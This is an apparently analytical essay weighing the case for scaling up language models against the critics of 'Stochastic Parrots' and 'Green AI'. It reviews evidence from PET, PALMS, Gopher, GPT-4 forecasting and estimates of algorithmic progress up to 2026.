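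Schwartz and colleagues argued that each of these factors brings diminishing returns. Performance rises at best with the logarithm of model size, they wrote, so each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the size again. In one image recognition example, a newer network used almost 35% more computation than its predecessor for an accuracy gain of 0.5%. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws show a similar pattern. Branwen noticed that the improvement in curves of this kind continued, while Schwartz and colleagues noticed how many more resources each step required. Both can be right, in which case the disagreement is about whether the next step is worth the resources.

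To find out what the field rewarded, Schwartz and colleagues read 60 papers from three leading AI conferences. Between 75% and 90% of the papers at each conference aimed at accuracy. At the two more experimental conferences, only 10% of papers at one and 20% at the other claimed a new result on efficiency. Bender and colleagues instead report that the survey found no papers with efficiency as a primary contribution. With samples this small (presumably 20 papers per conference, so 10% is two papers), the difference hardly affects the conclusion that efficiency brought researchers little credit.

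The critics mostly proposed better reporting. Schwartz and colleagues wanted researchers to publish the total number of arithmetic operations behind a result, because electricity use and running time depend on the hardware, and parameter counts can mislead. For example, AlexNet, an image network from 2012, has more parameters than the later ResNet but uses far less computation and is much less accurate. They also suggested that developers report how a language model performs after training on 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens, so that others could compete on the smaller amounts. This would be especially useful for languages in which more text is hard to find.

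"Green AI" was more favorable to large models than Bender and colleagues were. It said that heavy spending on computation still brought gains, though diminishing ones, and it presented its approach as an option, not a mandate. It counted the public release of pretrained models as a success for efficiency, since it saves other people from repeating the training. By that reasoning, one large run could replace many smaller ones, provided the developer shares the model. Bender and colleagues wrote that, for models of the size they were discussing, environmental impact should be the first consideration.

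### One system for everyone?

In *Against Scale* (2020), Alex Hanna and Tina Park criticize growth more broadly, without discussing language models. They object to "scale thinking" in technology companies, the belief that a good product is one that can serve more and more people without any change to its basic design. Such a product works best when its users are all alike, so people with unusual needs tend to get poor service or none.

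As an alternative, Hanna and Park describe Bed-Stuy Strong, a network of neighbours in Brooklyn who distributed money and food during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its volunteer developers deliberately didn't design for rapid growth. They looked for tools that would help volunteers notice how recipients differed, such as whether someone was elderly or lived with children, and the volunteers adapted the help accordingly. Hanna and Park accept that it's reasonable to want to reach as many people as possible. The obvious drawback of their approach is that some people go without help when a network like this declines to expand, and Hanna and Park don't estimate how many.

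"Scale" here means the number of people using the same product, not parameters, tokens or compute. Bender and colleagues don't cite the essay, though they thank Hanna for comments on their drafts. Both papers express suspicion of systems meant to suit everybody, whereas Branwen had been excited by GPT-3's generality. Bender made her objection explicit in the January 2022 session. She argued that a developer who tries to build something usable in all situations has to make it fair in all of them, which is impossible, but one who builds for a single community can find out the risks there. She said that she looked for research with a specific question and a real setting, and admitted that this was "swimming upstream", because the most prestigious work is presented as general.

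The case for specific systems is clearest for languages with little digital text. According to Bender and colleagues, more than 90% of the world's languages, with over a billion speakers between them, have little or no support from language technology. They praise Masakhane, a project in which African researchers and speakers build machine translation for their own languages without collecting terabytes of text. Sánchez García and Gasser also recommend this kind of work and rewrite the old saying as "there's no data like good data". This is a strong argument for funding such projects, but it is less relevant to English-language developers, who have terabytes of text.

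The critics named few technical alternatives to scaling. They asked for approaches that are effective "without being endlessly data hungry", and for attention to how models achieve their scores, but didn't single out a technique or set a dated target for one. Their programme is a set of criteria for choosing research, which makes it harder to check than Branwen's forecasts. It also had little immediate effect. Bender said in the same session that she had seen no big change in funding priorities, and that large companies had since released more and bigger models. The best she hoped for was that people would stop treating ever-larger models as inevitable.

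### Do the harms depend on size?

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg published one of the first detailed criticisms, *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, in January 2021, before the conference. He agreed with most of the paper and recommended it, but argued that "not a single criticism or concern in the paper is actually about model size" (Goldberg, 2021). Small models can also be wasteful, learn from bad text and produce abuse. He feared that the focus on size would lead people to think that small models were safe. He cited the Switch Transformer as a model that was both larger and more efficient, and the figures for Switch-C support this.

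The table compares his claim with the concerns in the paper. The right-hand column is an assessment based on the paper's own evidence.

| Concern | Does it grow with size? |
|---|---|
| Energy and money | Yes, with compute; parameter counts are a poor guide |
| Undocumented data | Yes, with the amount of text |
| Outdated social views | Indirectly: retraining a large model costs too much to do often |
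| Leaks of personal details | Yes: attackers could extract more from larger models |
| Biased or abusive text | Not necessarily: small models can learn it from the same sources |
| Readers taking the text for a person's | Probably, as far as size makes the text more fluent |
| Effort drawn away from other research | Partly: the main example is BERT |

Goldberg's "not a single" claim is therefore wrong. The passage on leaks is about models with very many parameters, and it cites an experiment in which larger models were easier to attack than smaller ones. He also sorted the paper's concerns into three groups (environmental harm, training data and parrot-like output), leaving out opportunity cost, the argument most relevant to what researchers should build. He was right that a smaller model would not fix the problem of biased and abusive text, which takes up much of the paper.

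Gebru replied on social media that the paper counted the amount of training data as part of a model's size. The text supports her, since it first describes size in terms of both parameters and data. Goldberg answered in an update that he hadn't read it that way. He added that the critics had still shown only that a large dataset isn't automatically a good one, without explaining why a dataset could be too big. The documentation rule does offer an explanation, because it makes a dataset too big when its makers can no longer describe it. But that limit depends on the budget for documentation rather than on the data. Goldberg saw no reason to expect a large amount of good text to be worse than a small amount, and nothing in the paper contradicts him. If good documentation became cheap, much of the critics' case against large datasets would disappear, though their objections to the cost of training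 would remain.

His other criticism was political. He read the paper as assuming that a model should reflect the world as its authors think it should be, but a historian, for example, might want a model that keeps all the prejudices of a period's writing. He later allowed that the passage might only be a list of things to watch out for. The two sides may not have disagreed much, since Bender said a year later that models which absorb bias could be useful to historians. Choosing data to suit the task would lead to the same conclusion.

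The critics considered what people might lose if the field turned away from larger models. Their example was speech recognition, where better language models had improved the automatic captions that help deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Bender and colleagues argued that the largest models were usually too slow for live captioning, and that researchers should look for other ways to improve captions. If captioning did turn out to need large models, they would keep the models for that purpose and try to limit the harm elsewhere, perhaps by marking machine-written text so that others could detect it. This concession covers a single application, and their paper contains no general estimate of benefits to weigh against the many harms and risks it lists.

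A reader called romanwerpachowski raised a different problem in a comment under Goldberg's post, which was that small datasets can miss small groups. A dataset that researchers often use to study fairness in German lending has 1,000 entries. Germany has about 60,000 Sorbs, a Slavic minority, in a population of some 83 million, so a random sample of 1,000 people would on average include fewer than one. The critics could answer that they asked developers to seek out communities that the internet underrepresents, not to sample at random. But that works only if the people choosing the data know which communities to look for. The commenter added that social scientists had selected their data by hand for decades and had often put their own prejudices into it. Bender and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with testing finished models for bias, since an auditor can miss a group by not knowing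 to check for it.

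## Where did the two bets contradict each other?

The scaling bet is mainly a forecast that larger training runs would produce more capable models, while the critics' bet is mainly advice about where researchers should put their effort. Both could be partly right, since models could keep improving for years even if the same money and talent would have done more good elsewhere. Both could also be wrong, if large models levelled off and the alternatives turned out to be no better.

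The two bets contradict each other in the assumptions behind the critics' advice. Telling researchers to turn away from ever-larger models is good advice only if the alternatives are better, so the critics' bet implies claims about what smaller models and curated data can do, what scale costs, and who benefits.

| Disputed claim | Would support the scaling bet | Would support the critics' bet |
|---|---|---|
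| Larger runs keep yielding general ability | Each generation of models improves on many tasks that nobody trained it for | Gains stop, or disappear once researchers remove accidental clues from the tests |
| Small or curated routes would yield as much for the same effort | Small models keep up only on a few chosen tasks, or only by learning from large ones | Small models or curated data match large models across the same range of tasks on the same total budget |
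| The gains justify the costs | Benefits to users clearly exceed the energy, money and research time spent | Costs grow faster than benefits, or fall on people who get little in return |
| The gains reach most languages and users | Quality rises in languages with little digital text, and by the users' own standards | Gains stay concentrated in English and a few other languages, or some groups find the newer models worse |

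The two bets clash most directly over smaller models and curated data. This is also the hardest dispute to settle, because nobody can rerun 2021 with the effort moved elsewhere. "Effort" could also mean computation, salaries or labelled examples, and an experiment that equalises one of these usually leaves the others unequal. Two people could accept all the same figures and still disagree about whether the gains outweigh the drawbacks, because one cares more about emissions and the other about medical research.

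### What do the critics say can be tested?

Mitchell and Bender both wrote about the phrase "stochastic parrot" again in 2026. In *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot* (March), Mitchell said it applies to language models, not to AI in general. In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* (May), Bender said the phrase is a description, not an empirical hypothesis, and that the original paper was about the drive for ever-larger models.

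If the phrase is only a description, no benchmark score can refute it, but it also can't support a forecast, because a system could fit the description and still get better at every task on Branwen's list.

Some of the original wording does sound factual, such as the claim that a language model's text isn't grounded in "any model of the world". Eryk Salvaggio (2026), who went through the passage sentence by sentence, reads this as a claim about the text, not about what is inside the network. He argues that a chatbot that can look up a train in a live timetable is more useful but still answers text with text. He finds it harder to accept the passage's claim that the text isn't grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, because developers now use human ratings to adjust their models to an imagined reader.

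Bender also sets a high standard for evidence of understanding. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) describes a debate in which she told Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that nobody should hide the data needed to check it. She added that a benchmark covers only part of the world. Bubeck was arguing that language models do understand, but he agreed that benchmarks can't show it. "General ability" in the table therefore has to mean performance on tasks. Bender's complaint about hidden data still applies to performance, because a model may reproduce memorized answers if the test questions were in its training data.

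Researchers can test much of the rest of the 2021 paper by measuring energy use, counting the institutions that still train competitive models, auditing datasets, and checking how far scores drop on tests without accidental clues. The paper's concern about effort drawn away from other research is the one most directly opposed to the scaling bet, but researchers can test it only in part, by comparing methods on a fixed budget. A slide by Bender (2025) that lists the paper's concerns leaves this one out.

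### Can the average rise while some users lose?

Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, ask what the improving line on a scaling graph actually measures. They distinguish the quality that people care about from the score that stands in for it. In their notation, π(D) is a model trained on dataset D. Its true quality for a population 𝒰 is μ*(𝒰, π(D)), which nobody can observe directly. Researchers instead compute a score, μ(U, π(D)), on a sample U from that population. Scaling laws describe the score, but people often use them to make claims about the quality. Diaz and Madaio then argue in four steps:

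1. A score reflects the people whose data went into the evaluation, and that depends on how the researchers collected it.
2. As the evaluation data grows, it includes more distinct groups of people.
3. Those groups can want different and incompatible things from a model.
4. The risk that a single score misjudges quality for some of them therefore grows with the data.

Suppose that 90 out of 100 users want a writing assistant to turn their writing into standard English, and the other ten want it to preserve their dialect. As the assistant gets better at producing standard English, its score for standard English rises, but the ten like it less. The usual fairness check, which calculates the same score separately for each group, would miss this because the assistant also gets better at "correcting" the ten users' sentences. The two groups need different scores. The argument therefore differs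 from the more familiar complaint that a system makes more errors for some groups than for others.

Diaz and Madaio support the third step with existing research. In one online survey, people from 233 countries and territories chose whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable accident, and their preferences varied considerably between cultures. Researchers in India found that fairness there involves caste and religion in ways that tests designed in the West don't cover.

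The second step is weaker. Benchmarks normally have a fixed set of questions, as Diaz and Madaio acknowledge, so training on more text doesn't bring more groups into the evaluation. The number of groups grows when a product gains users, but a small model with a billion users would have the same problem. Their argument, like the Hanna and Park essay they cite, is mostly about how many people share one system. It also establishes only a risk of loss, because groups that disagree about what is best may still all prefer the newer model to the older one.

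Their opening analogy partly favours larger models. In the "curse of multilinguality", a model that learns many languages gets worse at each of them because the languages compete for a limited number of parameters. If limited capacity is the cause, adding parameters should help. (They also describe performance as improving "superlinearly" with more data, which is the wrong way round for the laws of 2020. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, ten times more text cuts the loss by only about 20%.)

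They ran no experiment but proposed one, in which researchers would redraw the scaling curves using test data from a particular community and a measure of quality chosen by its members, then check whether performance still improves with scale. This would fairly test whether the gains reach most users.

### A model with 785 times fewer parameters

Four months after the GPT-3 paper, Schick and Schütze (2020) compared a small model with GPT-3 in *It's Not Just Size That Matters*. They used SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of English understanding, such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-3's prompt had included 32 solved examples per task. Schick and Schütze also used 32 labelled examples per task, but they used them to fine-tune ALBERT, a relative of BERT with 223 million parameters.

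Their method, pattern-exploiting training (PET), turns a task into a sentence with a gap. For a yes-or-no question, the input might be the passage and the question, followed by "Answer:" and a blank. The researchers usually wrote several such wordings and fine-tuned three copies of ALBERT on each. Together, the copies labelled up to 20,000 more examples whose answers had been removed. The researchers then trained a final model on those labels, much as in distillation. A variant called iPET repeats the labelling over several generations of models.

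GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on the SuperGLUE test questions, while ALBERT averaged 74.0 with PET and 75.4 with iPET. PET took a few hours on a single graphics processor. A 350-million-parameter version of GPT-3, closer to ALBERT's size, scored about 18 points lower than ALBERT with PET on the development questions. On this benchmark, a better method therefore made up for the whole difference in size.

The result depended heavily on ALBERT, however. On three of the tasks, PET averaged 71.8 with ALBERT, 63.7 with RoBERTa and 52.0 with a 345-million-parameter GPT-2, while GPT-3 averaged 65.4. Schick and Schütze suggest that part of the reason may be that ALBERT and RoBERTa read the text on both sides of a gap, while the GPT models read only what comes before it. The choice of examples mattered too. With three random sets of 32 examples, a version of PET without the final model averaged 68.0, 63.2 and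 67.6, so one fell behind GPT-3.

The parameter count also exaggerates the saving in computation. ALBERT reuses the same parameters in all 12 of its layers, which are 4,096 wide. A network of the same shape with separate parameters for each layer would have about 2.4 billion parameters and do roughly as much computation per token as ALBERT. GPT-3 therefore does about 70 times as much computation per token as ALBERT, although it has 785 times as many parameters.

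That is still a large gap, and it is good evidence for the critics on one kind of problem. Anyone who could label a few dozen examples didn't need GPT-3 to sort text into known categories. (A system with 11 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the full training sets, scored 89.3, far above both.) The experiment is much weaker evidence about general ability. PET produces a separate model for each task, somebody has to think up the wordings, and Schick and Schütze left text generation for future work. Branwen was excited that one model could attempt almost anything from a prompt, which a set of eight specialised classifiers can't do.

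### Eighty written answers

Curated data had an early success at OpenAI. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) changed how GPT-3 answered sensitive questions by fine-tuning it on 80 question-answer pairs. They first wrote down the position the model should take on eight topics, including health, relationships and terrorism. A professional writer then composed answers of 40 to 340 words. Seventy of the questions covered broad subjects such as history and science, and ten targeted the model's weak points. The answers total at most 27,200 words, compared with the 300 billion tokens used in GPT-3's original training.

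They fine-tuned all eight sizes of GPT-3. As a control, they fine-tuned other copies on 100 passages of similar length from books and Wikipedia, to see whether any good writing would have the same effect. Each model then answered 40 new questions three times. Human raters, who didn't know which model had written what, scored from 1 to 5 how well each answer matched the intended position.

For the largest model, the average rating across the eight topics rose from 2.9 to 3.9. The biggest gain was on human characteristics and behaviour (2.55 to 4.35), which included what makes a person beautiful, and the smallest was on terrorism (3.26 to 3.47). The model lost little of its general ability. On 18 tests of arithmetic, trivia and language, all but one of its scores changed by less than two points.

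The effect of fine-tuning grew with model size. On an automatic measure of toxicity, the unmodified 175-billion-parameter model had the highest average of the eight sizes, and after fine-tuning it had the lowest. The control model's average fell between the two. Diaz and Madaio cite this experiment as evidence that larger models produce more toxic text, but leave out that fine-tuning reduced toxicity most in the largest model.

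PALMS supports the critics' belief that a small amount of carefully chosen text can have a large effect, but it offers little support for curation as a replacement for scale. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close equivalent among the 80 examples, and Solaiman and Dennison suspected that the model was drawing on similar text from its original training. If they were right, the 80 examples mainly selected behaviour that GPT-3 had already learned from an enormous and largely undocumented collection of text. They also suggested that the number of examples needed might shrink steadily as models grow, though they didn't fit a curve. The critics had wanted developers to curate and document the original training text, which PALMS leaves unchanged.

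The raters were also judging how well the model's outputs agreed with positions that Solaiman and Dennison had chosen, in English and with American law in mind. The two researchers acknowledge this and say that writing such datasets for the many cultures affected would be difficult. The experiment shows that a developer can steer a large model cheaply, but it doesn't show that people with other values would consider the result better.

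### On which tasks did Gopher's size help?

DeepMind tested the effect of size more directly with Gopher. *Scaling Language Models* compares six models, from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of text. For each of 152 tasks, the researchers compared the full-sized Gopher's score with the best score from any model of up to 7.1 billion parameters. Gopher improved on that score by more than 25% on 79 tasks and by up to 25% on 57. On the other 16 it did no better, and sometimes worse.

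The gains were largest in medicine, science, technology, the social sciences and the humanities. On a test of recognising figures of speech, accuracy rose from 16.8% to 52.7%. (The paper reports this as a 314% increase, but the correct figure is 214%.) Across 57 exam subjects, Gopher averaged 60.0%, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3 and an estimated 89.8% for human experts. In September 2021, 73 forecasters had predicted, on average, that the best score would reach 57.1% by June 2022, so progress was faster than they had expected.

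Size helped least with mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense. Gopher did worse than smaller models in abstract algebra and high school mathematics. The smaller models were already fairly good at common sense, which left less room for a relative gain. But *Scaling Language Models* concludes that scale alone was unlikely to bring a breakthrough in some kinds of mathematics and logic. Later progress in mathematics wouldn't refute this if it also depended on new training methods.

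In a fact-checking test with no evidence to consult, larger models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but not at telling false claims from those that the available evidence couldn't settle. The researchers took this to mean that the larger models knew more facts but didn't have a deeper grasp of misinformation. This pattern fits Nostalgebraist's prediction of "highly impactful, but banal" models quite well, but it doesn't fit Branwen's expectation that reasoning would emerge from the last fractions of a bit, at least at this size.

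As with the eight GPT-3 models, these differences come from size and the computation that goes with it. The comparison doesn't test whether DeepMind could have used that computation better, and in 2022 DeepMind beat Gopher with Chinchilla, a smaller model trained on more text. The comparison also included no model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, so we can't tell from it whether abilities arrived gradually or suddenly.

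One of the 152 tasks has something for both sides. RACE consists of multiple-choice questions from English exams for Chinese school pupils, and guessing would give about 25%. These are the scores on the high school questions:

| System | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller Gopher model | 7.1 billion | 30.6% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 46.8% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 47.9% |
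| Gopher | 280 billion | 71.6% |
| Several fine-tuned ALBERT models combined | 223 million each | 90.5% |
| Paid online workers | | 69.4% |

Within the Gopher family, scores on RACE rose from little better than guessing in the smaller models to slightly above the online workers in the largest. Yet Megatron-Turing NLG, with nearly twice Gopher's parameters, did far worse, so something other than size must have mattered a great deal, perhaps the training text. The ALBERT models, which had trained on RACE's own practice questions, easily beat every large model. That result seems to support the critics, though DeepMind's researchers thought ALBERT might have been exploiting statistical quirks in the questions, the kind of misleading success that Bender and colleagues had warned about.

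## Did frontier models keep improving as training grew?

Between 2022 and December 2026 the best models kept improving, and on many tasks they improved faster than almost anyone had expected. It's much harder to say how much of this came from larger training runs, because most leading developers stopped publishing the figures needed to tell. DeepMind had earlier published Gopher's size, its training method and its scores on 152 tasks, so outsiders could work out how much the extra parameters had helped.

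### Forecasting GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The company couldn't afford to repeat such a large run with different settings, so it wanted to know the result in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how it trained much smaller models by the same method, none with more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to their losses:

$$L(C) = a \times C^{b} + c$$

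The constant c, which Kaplan and colleagues' formulas had left out, is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, OpenAI extended the curve to predict, very accurately, the model's final loss on internal code that wasn't in the training data.

Nostalgebraist had asked whether a lower loss makes a model noticeably smarter, and OpenAI's second forecast is more relevant to that. It concerned HumanEval, a set of programming problems in the language Python. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that work. Averaged over a group of problems, it roughly followed another power law:

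$$-\mathrm{E}[\log(\text{pass rate})] = \alpha \times C^{-k}$$

The left side is zero for a model that solves every problem on every attempt, and it rises as failures become more common. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Before training ended, it registered predictions based on models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were nearly as good. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

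So at least one useful ability improved with compute at a rate developers could calculate beforehand. But the method only works on problems that small models already solve sometimes, because it uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero. Developers can't use it to predict when a model will first do something that all smaller ones fail at, which is what Branwen's readers most wanted to know.

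GPT-4 was a large improvement on most tests. On a simulated bar exam, it scored around the 90th percentile of human candidates, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the 10th. On MMLU, a 57-subject exam, it scored 86.4%, up from Gopher's average of 60.0%. But it did no better than GPT-3.5 on two school English exams or the writing part of the GRE, a graduate admissions test. In competitive programming, it was still below the 5th percentile.

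GPT-4 did as well on multiple-choice exam questions before training on human feedback as after it, so these gains seem to have come mostly from pretraining. OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute and data makeup, citing competition and safety, so outsiders can't tell whether the gains came from more parameters, more text or better text. OpenAI disclosed that the training data included part of the practice set for GSM-8K, a test of school mathematics, which makes the jump on that test from 57.1% to 92.0% hard to interpret.

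### GPT-4.5 and the turn to reasoning

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which had about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* checks whether GPT-4.5 improved as much as that increase would predict. Its baseline is eight Llama 3 text models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, that Meta had released within eight months. Methods can't have changed much in that time, so these models' scores give a rough idea of how much pretraining compute alone improves performance. By that standard, GPT-4.5 did as well as a tenfold increase should, or slightly better.

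GPT-4.5 was still hard to sell. A page of technical notes called *GPT 4.5* lists its price as $75 per million tokens of input and $150 per million of output, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's everyday model. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster.

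Developers had meanwhile found that reinforcement learning was cheaper to scale than pretraining. From about September 2024 they released "reasoning models", which go through a long stage of reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model attempts problems whose answers can be checked, such as those in mathematics and programming, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. These models write out long chains of working before they answer, so they use more computation on each question. Users can often get a better answer by letting them work for longer.

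Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that most earlier models had used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for everything afterwards. With new reasoning methods, tripling the compute used after pretraining helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI supposes, for illustration, that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further. Spending that $2 million on reasoning methods instead would give the same overall performance with only $20 million of pretraining. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate that varies between benchmarks.

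Epoch AI thinks this is why GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 even though it probably took less compute to train. Previously, each whole-numbered GPT had used around 100 times more training compute than the one before. But the comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 covers only the final training run. Most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, and OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion that year to about $9 billion in 2025. Schwartz and colleagues' complaint about unreported trial runs applies here on a very large scale.

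Models released the year after GPT-5 showed continued progress, although some people had taken GPT-5 as proof that progress had stalled. *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, a post from the time, describes Washington "rapidly deciding that GPT-5 is a failure", but ranks the reasoning versions as the best in their classes. The pessimists had a better case against Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis, which held that simply enlarging the pretraining run would be enough, because the largest gains no longer came from that alone. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems was an additional idea, though it produced its gains by using much more compute.

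### The frontier in 2026

Most benchmarks become useless within a few years because the best models score close to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets around this with a statistical model that places the ability of every AI model and the difficulty of every benchmark on a single scale. Researchers can then compare models that never took the same tests. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of this kind, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics and Fable 5.1 in software engineering. (OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer versions of both.)

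The change is easiest to see in mathematics, because Gopher had done worse than smaller models in that subject. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by September 2026. That month, he adds, AI also seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

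In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

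These results contradict one of the clearest sceptical forecasts of 2021, nost's prediction that larger models' abstract reasoning would amount to little. But he was writing about models that learn by predicting text, and the systems of 2026 have also had long training on problems whose answers can be checked. Nobody has shown that a model of any affordable size would have achieved the same results through text prediction alone.

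### How much of the gain came from scale?

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The numbers below are also Epoch AI's estimates, except for the GPT-3 figure, which OpenAI published.

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
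| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | roughly 1–4 × 10^25 | 30–130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 110 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | over 10^26 | over 300 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 480 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 1,600 |

Several of these compute estimates are little more than informed guesses. Epoch AI labels the Opus 4 figure "speculative". It bases the Claude 3.7 Sonnet figure on a remark that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which could mean anything from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations. In mid-2026 Grok 4 was still the largest known training run, so the table does not include the most capable models.

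The gains may also have come from better methods and data, which let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Researchers usually call this saving algorithmic progress, and they multiply it by the growth in compute to get the growth in "effective compute". If a lab uses five times as much compute, and each operation achieves as much as three did before, its effective compute has grown 15-fold.

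Comparing models trained with similar compute shows the second factor, efficiency, directly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calculates from this that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year.

Other methods give a wide range of answers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the prices users pay, and found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, efficiency accounts for about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months, and with a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. These three figures are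 quite close.

At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates algorithmic progress at 16- to 60-fold a year by tracking the most efficient model to reach each level of ability. According to a reply, the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and the Grok models, which used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any successor looks like a breakthrough. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's overview, guesses tenfold a year, with an 80% range of two to 50, and admits that his answer may be partly arbitrary.

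These rates imply a rough division of the credit. If efficiency multiplies by s each year and compute by c, then efficiency's share of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, is

$$\frac{\ln s}{\ln s + \ln c}$$

With compute growing fivefold a year, efficiency accounts for about 40% of progress if it improves threefold a year and about 60% if it improves tenfold. Across Ho's full range, the share is 30% to 70%. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* puts it at 55%.

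However, the fivefold figure describes the largest runs, which didn't always produce the best models. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, it would account for about 70% of the growth over that period. Bigger final runs were therefore probably not the main cause of progress between 2023 and 2025.

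### Do efficiency gains themselves depend on scale?

The division above assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this and found that it often doesn't. The researchers wanted to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small transformers, removed modern improvements one at a time, and measured how much extra compute each model then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together with the switch to transformers, they made training 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM, the older type of network. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

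The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. For a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and for a better level 29 times as much. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. Extending the curves to the compute levels of 2023, they could account for an efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. Two changes explain most of it:

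$$\frac{\ln(352 \times 3.7)}{\ln(3{,}360)} \approx 0.88$$

The figure of 352 is for moving from LSTMs to transformers, and the figure of 3.7 is for Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to the balance between parameters and tokens. Both changes save more compute as training runs get larger.

If this is right, much of what looks like steady invention comes from a couple of inventions that help more as companies spend more on compute. It would also mean that the gains can't simply be divided between efficiency and scale. A laboratory that kept its models small would have gained less than a hundredfold from all these improvements, which counts against the critics' hope that work on efficiency could replace growth.

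The evidence is limited, though. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Ho points out that the conclusions about 2023 require extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out improvements in data, which he suspects account for most software progress. Companies now filter their training text heavily, generate some of it with other models, and tailor it to the tasks they care about. Ho also notes that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than methods that work best at large scale. This focus on data is closer to what the critics recommended, although they wanted curated data instead of larger models.

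Researchers can't answer this properly because companies keep the details of their models secret. To separate the causes of improvement, they would need the parameters, tokens, reinforcement learning compute and data of several generations of frontier models, and for most of those models they have none of these. Nobody outside the companies can plot the leading models of 2026 on a scaling curve or say whether Branwen's loss extrapolation held, so people guess. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, for instance, infers that models notably larger than GPT-4 that also used the latest methods appeared only in late 2025, and that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were probably the first. That may well be true, but a report from inside Google or Anthropic could disprove it.

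### Who expected this?

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a forecasting contest on AI benchmarks, which produced the MMLU forecast that Gopher beat. The forecasters did even worse on MATH, a set of competition problems for school pupils. They expected the best model to solve about 13% of the problems by June 2022 and considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model solved 50%. Steinhardt had found their forecast surprisingly bold and would have given a lower one himself.

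The winning model was Google's Minerva, a version of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM with further training on mathematical text. It wrote out its working and chose its final answer by majority vote over many attempts. The surprising result came partly from scale, but also from carefully chosen data and extra computation when answering.

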